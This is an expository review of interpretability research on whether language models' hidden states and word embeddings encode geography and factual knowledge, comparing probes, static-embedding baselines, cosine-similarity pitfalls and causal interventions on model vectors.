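Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, summed up the idea as "cities that are located together are debated together". They applied latent semantic analysis to each of three newspapers, counting how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compressing the counts to 300 numbers per word. They then computed the cosine for every pair of the 50 largest US cities and had a program place similar cities close together on a plane. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles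 Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

These correlations are modest, but Louwerse and Zwaan used the true positions only to line up the finished map, so the geography can't have come from a probe. Their method also resembles the similarity test, because both start from a table of cosines.

Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state. This could have produced the result, so Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the analysis on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other. The correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.56 for 28 students in Memphis who marked the cities on a blank sheet. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) also used the method to recover the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

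Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, instead trained a probe, a linear map from static embeddings to points on a globe. They fitted it on 124 cities and tested it on 316 others. The mean error was 1,437 km for latent semantic analysis, 1,686 km for fastText and between 2,044 and 3,776 km for versions of GloVe, compared with about 10,000 km for random vectors. The largest errors came mainly from cities that share a name with someone or something more famous, such as *Kobe* (the basketball player Kobe Bryant) and *Bismarck*. Konkol and colleagues drew the generous conclusion that the embeddings capture "nontrivial knowledge about the world", although the vectors contain only co-occurrence information.

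### Why co-occurrence produces a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why this works. Methods such as Word2Vec approximately compress a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which has one value for each pair of words:

PMI(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear close together, and P(i) × P(j) is how often they would if they were unrelated. If two words appear together ten times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3.

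Karkada and colleagues proved that when items are evenly spaced, as months and years are, and the PMI of any two depends only on the distance between them, each main direction in which the vectors vary is a wave. The strongest waves are the longest. On a map, these would separate east from west or north from south, while weaker, shorter waves would add local detail. A linear probe can recover coordinates by adding up a few of the waves. The US states are not evenly spaced, so the researchers computed the pattern numerically for the 48 contiguous ones. It agreed well with word embeddings and with a language model's hidden states.

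The strong waves also contribute most to the dot product of two vectors, so cosine similarity mainly reflects rough position. Rough position is enough to produce a same-country gap.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from their table of Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) Words such as *ski* occur more often near *December* than near *August*, and a handful of these seasonal words was enough to rebuild the circle. If the same holds for places, dropping pairs of cities that often occur together will not remove the effect of co-occurrence from a similarity test, because thousands of other words still connect the cities. However, *Reconstructing Maps from Text* found that traditional models of this kind need direct co-occurrence to reproduce a map. Indirect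 links may be enough only when there is a lot of text.

### Probes of larger language models

Gurnee and Tegmark moved the debate to modern language models. They gave Llama-2 the names of their 39,585 cities, landmarks and natural features, took the hidden state at the last token, and fitted linear probes to latitude and longitude. They scored the probes on new places with R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always guessing the average)

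R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative for one worse than always guessing the average value. R² was 0.88 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.90 for 13 billion and 0.91 for 70 billion. A non-linear probe did barely better.

The researchers knew that a probe could succeed just by recognising the country, so they left one country at a time out of its training. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction was. Random predictions would score 0.5. Leaving the country out raised the error from about 0.07 to between 0.16 and 0.17. The predictions were usually in the right direction but at the wrong distance.

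Gurnee and Tegmark reasonably call this "weak evidence" for a learned map, noting that the model could have features for larger regions as well as for countries. A probe that identified only the continent and put each place at a random spot on it would already score about 0.12, by a rough calculation from the number of places on each continent.

Gurnee and Tegmark accurately describe the tasks in the 2021 city study by Liétard and colleagues, and its conclusion that the information is "limited". But they say that its largest model, with 345 million parameters, is 500 times smaller than the largest Llama-2, which has 70 billion. The ratio is about 200. More importantly, they don't mention that Word2Vec did about as well as the language models in that study, and they didn't test static embeddings on their own places. Barenholtz wrongly says that they criticised the 2021 study for covering only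 a few hundred cities. They made that remark about older work, such as that of Louwerse and Zwaan, and the 2021 study used 3,527 cities.

Godey and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to eleven families of models on nearly the same places. Even tiny models gave a recognisable map. Larger models did better, possibly in part because their vectors are longer. Godey and colleagues tested this by joining each vector to a copy of itself, which made the results slightly worse. This is a weak control because a copy gives the probe no new information. Barenholtz made a better comparison by reducing every vector to 300 numbers. Llama-2-7B's R² fell only from 0.88 to between 0.86 and 0.87, so vector length explains little.

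Godey and colleagues also found smaller errors for places in countries that the training text names more often, although the correlation was mild. Population made no difference. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal between countries. So the models' accuracy about places depends on what people write about, which both sides would expect.

### The same places with static embeddings

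In 2026, Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test with the same places, the same split into training and test sets, and the same type of probe, but replaced the hidden states with static embeddings from GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. Averaging Llama-2's input vectors over a name's tokens gave similar values, 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. A probe can therefore reach well over half of Gurnee and Tegmark's R² without any processing by the model's layers.

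An average of word vectors can't tell two places with the same name apart. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. These were the results for the 5,984 test places that have one:

| Vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Order within countries (r) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
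| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia, which is true of R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² is calculated from squared errors, so predicting that a few places are on the wrong side of the world can cancel out a large advantage in accuracy on typical places.

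The article vectors also have advantages over a language model. Each vector is already matched to the right place, whereas a language model has to work out the place from its name. The vectors come from Wikipedia, as does the list of places, and their training used the links between articles as well as the words around those links. Barenholtz therefore presents them as an existence proof rather than a fair competitor. They show that fixed associations can support this much decoding once the place a name refers to is known.

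Most of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying the right country. Guessing that each place is at its country's average position explains 96% to 97% of the variation, more than any of the probes. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to at least 0.93. So the differences that the probe predicted within countries made its predictions less accurate overall.

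The hidden states do contain information about position within countries. Barenholtz removed from them everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe. R² dropped to almost zero, as expected, but the correlation with true position within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe apparently missed much of the local detail because it mainly fitted the differences between countries. After Barenholtz also removed what the static embeddings could predict beyond the country, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.

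This is the study's best evidence for something beyond static associations, and it doesn't fit well with the paper's summary that every representation orders places poorly within countries. It isn't conclusive, because the new probe covers only the two language models, and static embeddings might improve in the same way.

Barenholtz also left one continent at a time out of the probe's training data. With every set of vectors, the predictions were then worse than guessing the average, with an R² for longitude of −0.64 for Llama-2 and −0.89 for GloVe. But this test is very hard for a linear probe. When the Americas were left out, the probe had to predict longitudes far outside the range it had seen, and its median error was over 140 degrees with every set of vectors. The probe could fail in this way even if the vectors formed an accurate globe, because longitude isn't a linear function of position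 on a globe.

In the same test on historical figures, the language models had a small advantage. When whole periods were left out, R² for the year of death was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, and negative for all the static embeddings that Barenholtz tested. With a random split, the article vectors did about as well as Llama-2, with R² values of 0.80 and 0.82 respectively.

The pattern extends beyond maps and dates to pain and emotion. Other researchers had found that the hidden states of 25 models separate descriptions of pain from similar sentences without pain, with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged static embeddings reached 0.85 to 0.88. The static embeddings also assigned stories to the right one of 12 emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. The language model that wrote the stories had been told never to name the emotion, but a story about grief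 that leaves out the word *grief* still contains other words associated with it.

To find words that could help a probe predict coordinates, Barenholtz looked for those whose similarity to a place name varies with longitude. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, and western ones to names such as *ucla* and *purdue*, two American universities, although none of these words describes a location.

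Barenholtz's largest model had only 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023, so the results may not hold for current models. But averaging static word vectors ignores word order and gives *sharp* the same vector in *a sharp pain* and *a sharp suit*, so word associations can do at least as well as the static results show.

### Running the static baseline

A same-country gap is exactly the kind of coarse sorting at which static embeddings do well. In the original experiment, Word2Vec's rescaled gap was as large as that of the best language model. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without a static baseline for the same concepts, which needs no access to the language model and takes little time:

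1. Download at least two sets of static embeddings. GloVe's 6-billion-word version covers 400,000 lower-case words. Word2Vec's Google News version has 3 million entries, including phrases such as *New_York*.
2. Look up each concept. Use a phrase entry if there is one, and otherwise average the vectors of the words in the name.
3. Drop every concept that any of the sets lacks, and recompute the language model's results on the remaining ones.
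4. Compute the rescaled gap, the AUC and the gap for each category, with the same pairs for all the vectors.
5. Run the permutation test on each set of vectors, and use the bootstrap to compare the language model with the static embeddings.
6. If many names are ambiguous, repeat the comparison with Wikipedia2Vec's article vectors.

Step 3 matters because rare names are harder for any model. For example, Llama-2's R² was about 0.9 for places with an article vector and 0.7 for those without. The phrase entries in step 2 keep names from looking similar just because they share a word such as *San*.

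Static embeddings differ a lot in quality. On the same cities, Konkol and colleagues' worst GloVe version had more than twice the error of their best method. The safest baseline is whichever static embeddings do best, because this choice, unlike choosing the language model's best layer, can only make the model's advantage look smaller.

| Outcome | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| The language model and the static embeddings do about equally well | The vectors separate the categories, but the gap is no evidence of more than word associations |
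| The language model does clearly better | It has something that these static embeddings lack |
| Only the language model is above chance | The same, with stronger evidence |
| The static embeddings do better | Cosine may be missing information in the hidden states; check the layer and any dominant dimensions, then try a probe |
| Neither is above chance | Cosine doesn't detect the distinction, though a probe still might |

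Suppose the 12 diseases from the medical example give an AUC of 0.80 with a language model and 0.74 with GloVe, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.17. The tester can report that the model's vectors group diseases by organ, but not that they do so better than GloVe's.

Even a clear advantage for the language model has several possible causes. Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Google News Word2Vec on about 100 billion words, so Llama-2 may just have better co-occurrence statistics. It may also be better at working out which place or person a name refers to, which is the likely explanation if the advantage disappears with article vectors. If the advantage is large for the continent step but close to zero for the country step, the language model is better only at the coarse sorting.

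### Whether learning from co-occurrence makes it less real

The obvious reply is that the model learned geography from co-occurrence, and that learning it this way doesn't make it false. Liétard and colleagues treated co-occurrence and knowledge as compatible. They concluded that language models extract limited geographic knowledge from "higher-order co-occurrence statistics", and they credited Word2Vec with it too.

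According to Louwerse and Zwaan, the statistics contain real geography because people's knowledge of which cities are close together affects which ones they mention together. Readers may then learn this geography from the text. The city positions derived from newspapers accounted for 16% to 35% of the variation in the students' estimates, though the students could also have learned from maps or travel. Similarly, in Karkada and colleagues' result for months, the circle survived the deletion because the seasons affect the use of many words. The circle therefore reflects a fact about the year rather than an accident of which month names appear side by side.

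This reply works if "knows" only means that the information is present in the vectors, but by that definition GloVe and Word2Vec also know geography. Crediting a language model with knowledge in a stronger sense requires a result that static embeddings can't match. Barenholtz doesn't deny that language models may have world models, but argues that accurate decoding of new items is not enough to show that they do.

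One way to go beyond static embeddings, which can't answer questions, is to ask a language model directly. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) asked the first LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters for the coordinates of the 3,527 cities from the 2021 study. With one wording, it answered for 89% of them, with a mean error of 864 km. The best Word2Vec probe in 2021 had an error of 2,612 km. But coordinates appear in print, so the model may have memorised some of them as strings of digits. Their largest improvement, an error of 386 km, came from a wording for which the model answered for only 31% of the cities, probably those whose coordinates it had seen.

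### Results that would separate the two views

Two cities in the same country share most of the vocabulary about language and institutions that distinguishes one country from another. A tester can therefore look within countries, where closer cities should have higher cosines. For each country with enough cities, the tester correlates the cosines of city pairs with the distances between them, then averages the correlations over countries. Shuffling the cities within each country gives the correlation expected by chance, and static embeddings provide the baseline. A clear advantage for the language model on this test would be stronger evidence than an advantage in the same-country gap.

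**Regions left out of training.** A probe trained without any places in Spain can't have learned from its examples where Spain is. Leaving out countries is more informative than leaving out continents, because it demands less extrapolation. Predicting a point on a globe, as Konkol and colleagues did, avoids the jump in longitude at the edge of a flat map. jacob_drori fitted a globe-based probe to Llama-3-8B, with an average error of 535 miles (about 860 km). However, that test split the places at random and excluded about 7,000 whose country the model couldn't name, so it doesn't settle whether the model represents more about a place's location than its country. Cosine similarities don't require leaving regions out, because they aren't fitted to coordinates.

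Barenholtz proposes testing items whose names and usual neighbours suggest the wrong location. Baton Rouge, for example, has a French name but is in Louisiana. If a model's vectors place many such cities correctly and averaged word vectors don't, the words in the name can't explain the difference. The comparison should include article vectors, which also reflect what people write about the city itself.

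Karkada and colleagues gave a language model prompts that showed *May* was the month, and the arrangement of the months' vectors became more circular from layer to layer. A static baseline cannot reproduce that change because it has only one vector for *May*. A similar test for cities would put an ambiguous name such as *Birmingham* after a sentence that describes the local accent or cuisine without naming a country or city, and measure whether the name's vector moves towards English or American cities. The baseline would be the average static embedding of the words in that sentence, because the context may shift the vector only by adding regional vocabulary.

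## Whether similar vectors mean the model can use the knowledge

A model can have a larger gap than any static baseline and still not use the difference between categories when it answers questions. In principle, two models can give the same answers even if the cosines between their vectors differ. In practice, cosines do follow a model's behaviour to some extent, but the best evidence that a model uses the information comes from changing its vectors and seeing how its answers change.

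### Same outputs, different cosines

The clearest proof concerns unembeddings, the output vectors that a model uses to score each token. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, takes any two tokens with different unembeddings and constructs two new models that give every token the same probability as the original model for any text. The cosine between the two tokens' unembeddings is 1 in one new model and −1 in the other.

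The construction adds one vector v to all the unembeddings. For a hidden state h, the score of a token with unembedding g then changes like this:

h · (g + v) = h · g + h · v

The extra h · v is the same for every token, so it multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but the directions of the vectors change.

Nielsen's example has five labels in two dimensions. Here is what happens to the first two:

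| Vector added to all five | First label | Second label | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 |
| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 |
| (−1.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) | 1 |

So a high cosine between the unembeddings of *dog* and *cat* doesn't show that the model gives the two words similar probabilities.

Centring removes this freedom, because subtracting the mean also subtracts v. Nielsen shows that the cosine is still an unreliable guide. In a second example, the centred unembeddings (−0.9, 0.3) and (−0.9, −0.3) have a cosine of 0.8, but their labels can never tie for first place, because another label scores higher whenever they tie. Another pair has a cosine of −0.6 and can tie for first. The high-cosine pair is less of a problem than it sounds, though, because its labels can still be likely together. For the hidden state (−1,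 0), they have a probability of 30% each, and the top label has 33%.

Nielsen points out that the theorem doesn't cover hidden states. Adding v to every hidden state changes a token's score by v · g, which differs between tokens, so the probabilities change.

*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) shows which cosines are informative. A language model ranks token A above token B when h · (A − B) is positive, where h is the model's hidden state and A and B are the tokens' vectors. Adding the same vector to both A and B can change the cosine between them, but it leaves A − B, and therefore the ranking, unchanged. The cosines between all such differences determine which rankings the model can produce. Cosines between the label vectors themselves are informative for sigmoid classifiers, including Word2Vec, because these decide on each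 label separately. A label with vector g applies when h · g is positive, so two labels whose vectors have a cosine of −1 can never apply together.

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found that rescaling the vectors in linear recommender models can change their cosine similarities without changing any prediction. These models predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector, so multiplying the first number of every item vector by 3 and dividing the first number of every user vector by 3 leaves the predictions the same. But if two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. Rescaling the second number instead lowers it to −0.8. When there are as many dimensions as items, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine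 of 0.

This freedom depends on how training penalises large values. It remains when the penalty applies to the product of the user and item tables. Penalising each table separately removes it and makes the solution unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues add that even unique cosines are not necessarily the ones that best reflect meaning. They expect similar problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models.

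The last step of a language model is also a dot product, between the final hidden state and each token's unembedding vector. Doubling one coordinate of every final hidden state and halving the same coordinate of every unembedding vector therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the cosines between the hidden states. Standardising the dimensions cancels this rescaling, which is another reason to repeat the similarity test with standardised vectors.

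A tester can't work out from the cosines alone how the model will answer. But training doesn't necessarily produce arbitrary cosines. The equivalent models are ones that someone could build, and a gap between cosines that passes a permutation test is still a fact about the model being tested.

### Ranking answers by cosine

Jinno and colleagues' DEER method uses cosines to test factual knowledge. To find out whether a model knows what kind of thing a deer is, Jinno and colleagues proceed like this:

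1. Give the model eight solved examples from a database, followed by "deer, hypernym," with the answer missing. (A hypernym is a broader category.)
2. Take the last hidden state, from which the model would predict the answer.
3. For each possible answer, such as *mammal*, get a vector from its name and a short description with PromptEOL's one-word prompt.
4. Rank the possible answers by their cosine with the vector from step 2.

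They compared the results with LAMA, an established test by Petroni and colleagues that ranks answers by the probability the model gives them. Both methods used the same vector for the question, so they differed only in what they compared it with. The 596 questions came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and each had 4,948 possible answers. The correlations are between the logarithms of the ranks that the two methods gave the right answer:

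| Model | Correlation of ranks | Right answer first (DEER / LAMA) | Right answer in top ten (DEER / LAMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.50 | 0.3% / 0.5% | 2% / 7% |
| OPT-350M | 0.50 | 0.5% / 3% | 4% / 7% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.74 | 3% / 6% | 14% / 16% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.80 | 9% / 22% | 35% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 9% / 1% | 35% / 30% |

For OPT-6.7B, ranking answers by cosine similarity puts the right one in the top ten about as often as ranking them by probability does, but puts it first less than half as often.

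Llama 3's results show that LAMA isn't a perfect standard either. With this prompt, the model ranked the right answer in the top ten for 30% of questions but first for only 1%, so some wrong token probably tends to come first whatever the question. DEER also has an advantage because its possible answers come with descriptions, from which a model may infer a fact it didn't know. Since the two methods agree so well, Jinno and colleagues think this effect is small.

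DEER compares an answer with a question that specifies a relation, such as "capital of", while the similarity gap compares two names without any question. DEER's results therefore support using cosine to estimate what a model is about to output, but they don't show that a high cosine between *Rome* and *Italy* means the model can answer questions about the two.

### Cosines and the model's own word choices

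The comparison by Schiekiera and colleagues is closer to the similarity test because it uses cosines between single words. Similarities derived from a model's own choices of related words predicted its hidden-state cosines better than similarities from fastText's static embeddings, which reflect word statistics. Averaged over the eight models, the correlation was 0.43 for the model's choices and 0.20 for fastText.

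The average cosines of the other seven models predicted the eighth model's cosines better still, with a correlation of 0.74. A formula based on fastText, BERT and the other models explained about 57% of the variation in a model's cosines, and adding that model's own choices and free associations raised this to only about 59%. Most of what can be predicted about a model's cosines is therefore common to many models rather than specific to how that model behaves.

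The agreement is also weak for close neighbours. On average, only one of the five words nearest to a given word by cosine was among the five nearest according to the model's choices. And picking related words is much easier than answering a factual question. Schiekiera and colleagues note that their results are correlational and suggest changing the hidden states to see whether the choices shift.

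### Predicting which questions a model can answer

A trained probe can estimate how much a model knows about a person or thing from the vector of its name. Gottesman and Geva (2024) built such a probe, KEEN, in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They put each name after the words "This document describes" and took the hidden states of the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way up the model. The probe learned to predict what share of questions about that person or thing the model would answer correctly. The dataset had 3,472 names, with about five questions each.

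KEEN's predictions for new names had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the actual share of the model's statements that were true, depending on the model. For Wikipedia page views, the correlation was only 0.25 to 0.32. KEEN predicts an overall score for each name. It might estimate that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon is true, but it can't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

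In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) used one model's vectors to predict another model's accuracy on individual facts. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether thousands of statements were true, then fitted a linear layer to a text-embedding model's vectors to predict which statements GPT-4o-mini would judge correctly. For true statements from DBpedia, the best predictions were right 91% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common outcome. The method did much worse for GPT-4o on facts from YAGO, another database, where the best score was 60% and the same guessing strategy scored 51%.

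If one model's vectors can predict what another model knows, a successful prediction doesn't show that the vector contains the facts. The probe may only recognise topics that the model knows well. This may also partly explain KEEN's success. One version of KEEN gave positive weight to words such as *Senator* and *Players*, and Pythia 12B answered more questions correctly about a sample of politicians and football clubs than about the average name.

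### Information without the right answers

Gottesman and Geva also show that a vector can keep facts the model no longer states. They trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time. Its accuracy on other subjects fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. The researchers then picked 85 subjects for which accuracy and KEEN score had diverged. Accuracy on these subjects had dropped from 50% to 24%, while the average KEEN score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49.

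They then took these subjects' hidden states from a middle layer of the retrained model and put them into its second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the later layers. Accuracy rose by 24 percentage points, almost back to its original level. The vectors still contained the facts, but the later layers had been suppressing them. A tester who measured only the similarity gap before and after this training might well have found no change.

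Gekhman and colleagues call this kind of mismatch hidden knowledge. They say a model has it when a method that uses the model's hidden states finds clearly more knowledge than every method limited to its output probabilities. Researchers can test only some output-based methods, so an untested one might still find some of the knowledge they count as hidden.

**False but associated answers.** A model can also use the connection between two concepts and get the answer wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with *Chicago*. The two names often occur together, but Obama was born in Honolulu. (Their example of a true completion, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. He taught there, but went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

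Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 prompts of this kind to Llama 3 8B, which completed 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others.

The model's internal states for associated errors looked much like those for correct answers. Probes that used hidden states or attention distinguished correct answers from the other errors with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.69. A probe on the subject's hidden state, as in KEEN, scored 0.65 for associated errors. Part of the resemblance follows from the sorting, because the researchers selected errors that depend on the subject's name. But disturbing the hidden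 states, which the sorting did not use, also affected correct answers and associated errors in much the same way.

In this study, the prompts about subjects the model knew least about had the most similar vectors. In layer 25, the last hidden states of prompts with correct answers had an average cosine of about 0.2 with each other, as did those of prompts with associated errors. For the other errors, which involved the least-known subjects, the average was about 0.5, probably because the vectors contained little besides the wording the prompts shared. A category of obscure names could have a high within-category similarity for the same reason, so it is worth checking whether the model can answer any questions about its members.

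### Right answers without a gap

*Bongard* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch. A model answered multiple-choice questions with 99.6% accuracy, but the average cosine was almost the same for answer vectors that belonged together (0.9949) as for unrelated ones (0.9929). Anisotropy is part of the reason, since the gap grows to 0.28 after rescaling.

Even after centring, picking the answer with the nearest vector would have missed the correct option. The vector at the model's decision point had a centred cosine of 0.46 with the vector for saying yes to the correct option and 0.54 with the vector for saying no to a wrong one. The model did better because it compared the options with a formula learned in training, which can weight the numbers in the vectors differently from cosine.

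*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where linear probes separated the personas in a conversation better than cosine similarity did. The paper recommends a check that also suits the similarity test. The tester repeats the cosine analysis twice, first with only the directions that a probe relies on, then with the same number of top principal components. If the categories separate only in the probe's directions, the vectors contain the distinction and the other directions hide it. The probe has to be trained on concepts outside the test, or it may simply fit the labels. Even then, the check doesn't show that the model uses the information.

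### What counts as use

Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a model's vectors can match the world without representing it. Such matches are easy to find, and some are accidental. Suppose the colours of the neurons in someone's brain happened to match a pattern in the person's surroundings. The colours wouldn't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

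Williams counts a match only if the model's processing responds to the relation between the vectors and the model succeeds at its task because that relation matches the world. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that adding a single vector inside a model could change its answer from a country to the country's capital, such as from *China* to *Beijing*, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that models can use one relation between vectors, their offset, but it doesn't show that they respond to how close two vectors are, which is what the similarity gap measures.

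Whether a model succeeds also depends on its task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered *Warsaw* would be wrong about Poland, but it would correctly predict what people write, which is what next-token training rewards. Later training on human ratings can reward true answers, so the same vectors may support a stronger claim about a chatbot's knowledge than about that of a model trained only on text.

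### Changing the vectors

Researchers test whether a model uses the knowledge in a vector by changing the vector inside the model and checking whether the answer changes to match. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) did this for geography with two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Ranking countries by cosine distance matched ranking them by real distance poorly, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

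Chen and colleagues therefore used trained probes for the intervention. GPT-Neo had to complete sentences saying which country a city is in. They took the hidden state of the city's last token in layer 12 and changed it in 80 small steps, so that the probe's estimate moved either towards the city's true position or away from it. Moving the estimate closer raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by 50 points, to almost zero.

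Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses the location, and suggest that accuracy barely rose because the model was already close to its best. But an estimate can move much further away from the true position than towards it, and a large enough change in almost any direction would probably make the answer wrong. The only control with random changes that they describe is for a separate classifier, trained to name the country from the last layer.

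Their most specific result also came from that classifier. When they moved *Tokyo* towards Buenos Aires, the scores of Argentina and Brazil rose and those of Japan and China fell, though not by enough to change the answer. A shift towards the right alternative is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because damage alone wouldn't raise the scores of South American countries in particular.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) removed the features that mattered most for spatial tasks from a model's hidden states. Accuracy fell by 29% on questions about orientation and by 14.5% on tasks that require following spatial instructions step by step. Removing non-spatial features made almost no difference, so general damage can't explain the drop. The study also replaced hidden states with ones from a different spatial situation, and the answers shifted towards that situation. The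 effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shifting a model's hidden state along a direction for a relation such as "left of" or "above" changed the model's answer as intended in 74.3% of cases. The researchers applied the shift at the last token, just before the model answered, so it may have directly made the word *left* or *right* more likely without changing how the model represented the objects' positions.

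An example from a model that processes images is closer to the question about cities. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced half of the location features for a picture of Egypt's Step Pyramid with those for the Trevi Fountain. The model then described the picture as "the Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy". The location changed and the object stayed the same, as one would expect if the model uses these features for location. But this is a single success, and longer descriptions became unstable.

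**An intervention for the similarity gap.** A tester can change the very difference that the gap measures. If the vectors have length 1 and the two categories are large and equal in size, the gap depends only on the distance between the category averages:

similarity gap ≈ ½ × |average of category 1 − average of category 2|²

For French and Japanese cities, the test could go like this:

1. At the layer used for the similarity test, average the hidden states of the French cities, leaving out Lyon, and those of the Japanese cities.
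2. Give the model the prompt "Lyon is in the country of". Subtract the French average from the hidden state of Lyon's last token and add the Japanese average.
3. Measure how much the probability of *Japan* rises and that of *France* falls.
4. Repeat with random changes of the same length, and with the difference between two groups of cities drawn at random, scaled to that length.
5. Ask a question whose answer should stay the same, such as whether Lyon is a city or a river.
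6. Repeat all of this for many cities.

If *Japan* gains far more from this change than from the random ones, and the answer to the unrelated question stays the same, the model very likely uses the distinction. A failure is harder to interpret, because the change may have been made at too late a layer. According to earlier work that Cheang and colleagues describe, a model collects facts about a subject at its name in the early layers, and attention moves them to the end of the prompt in the middle layers. After that, changing the name's vector has little effect, so the tester should try several earlier layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the information.
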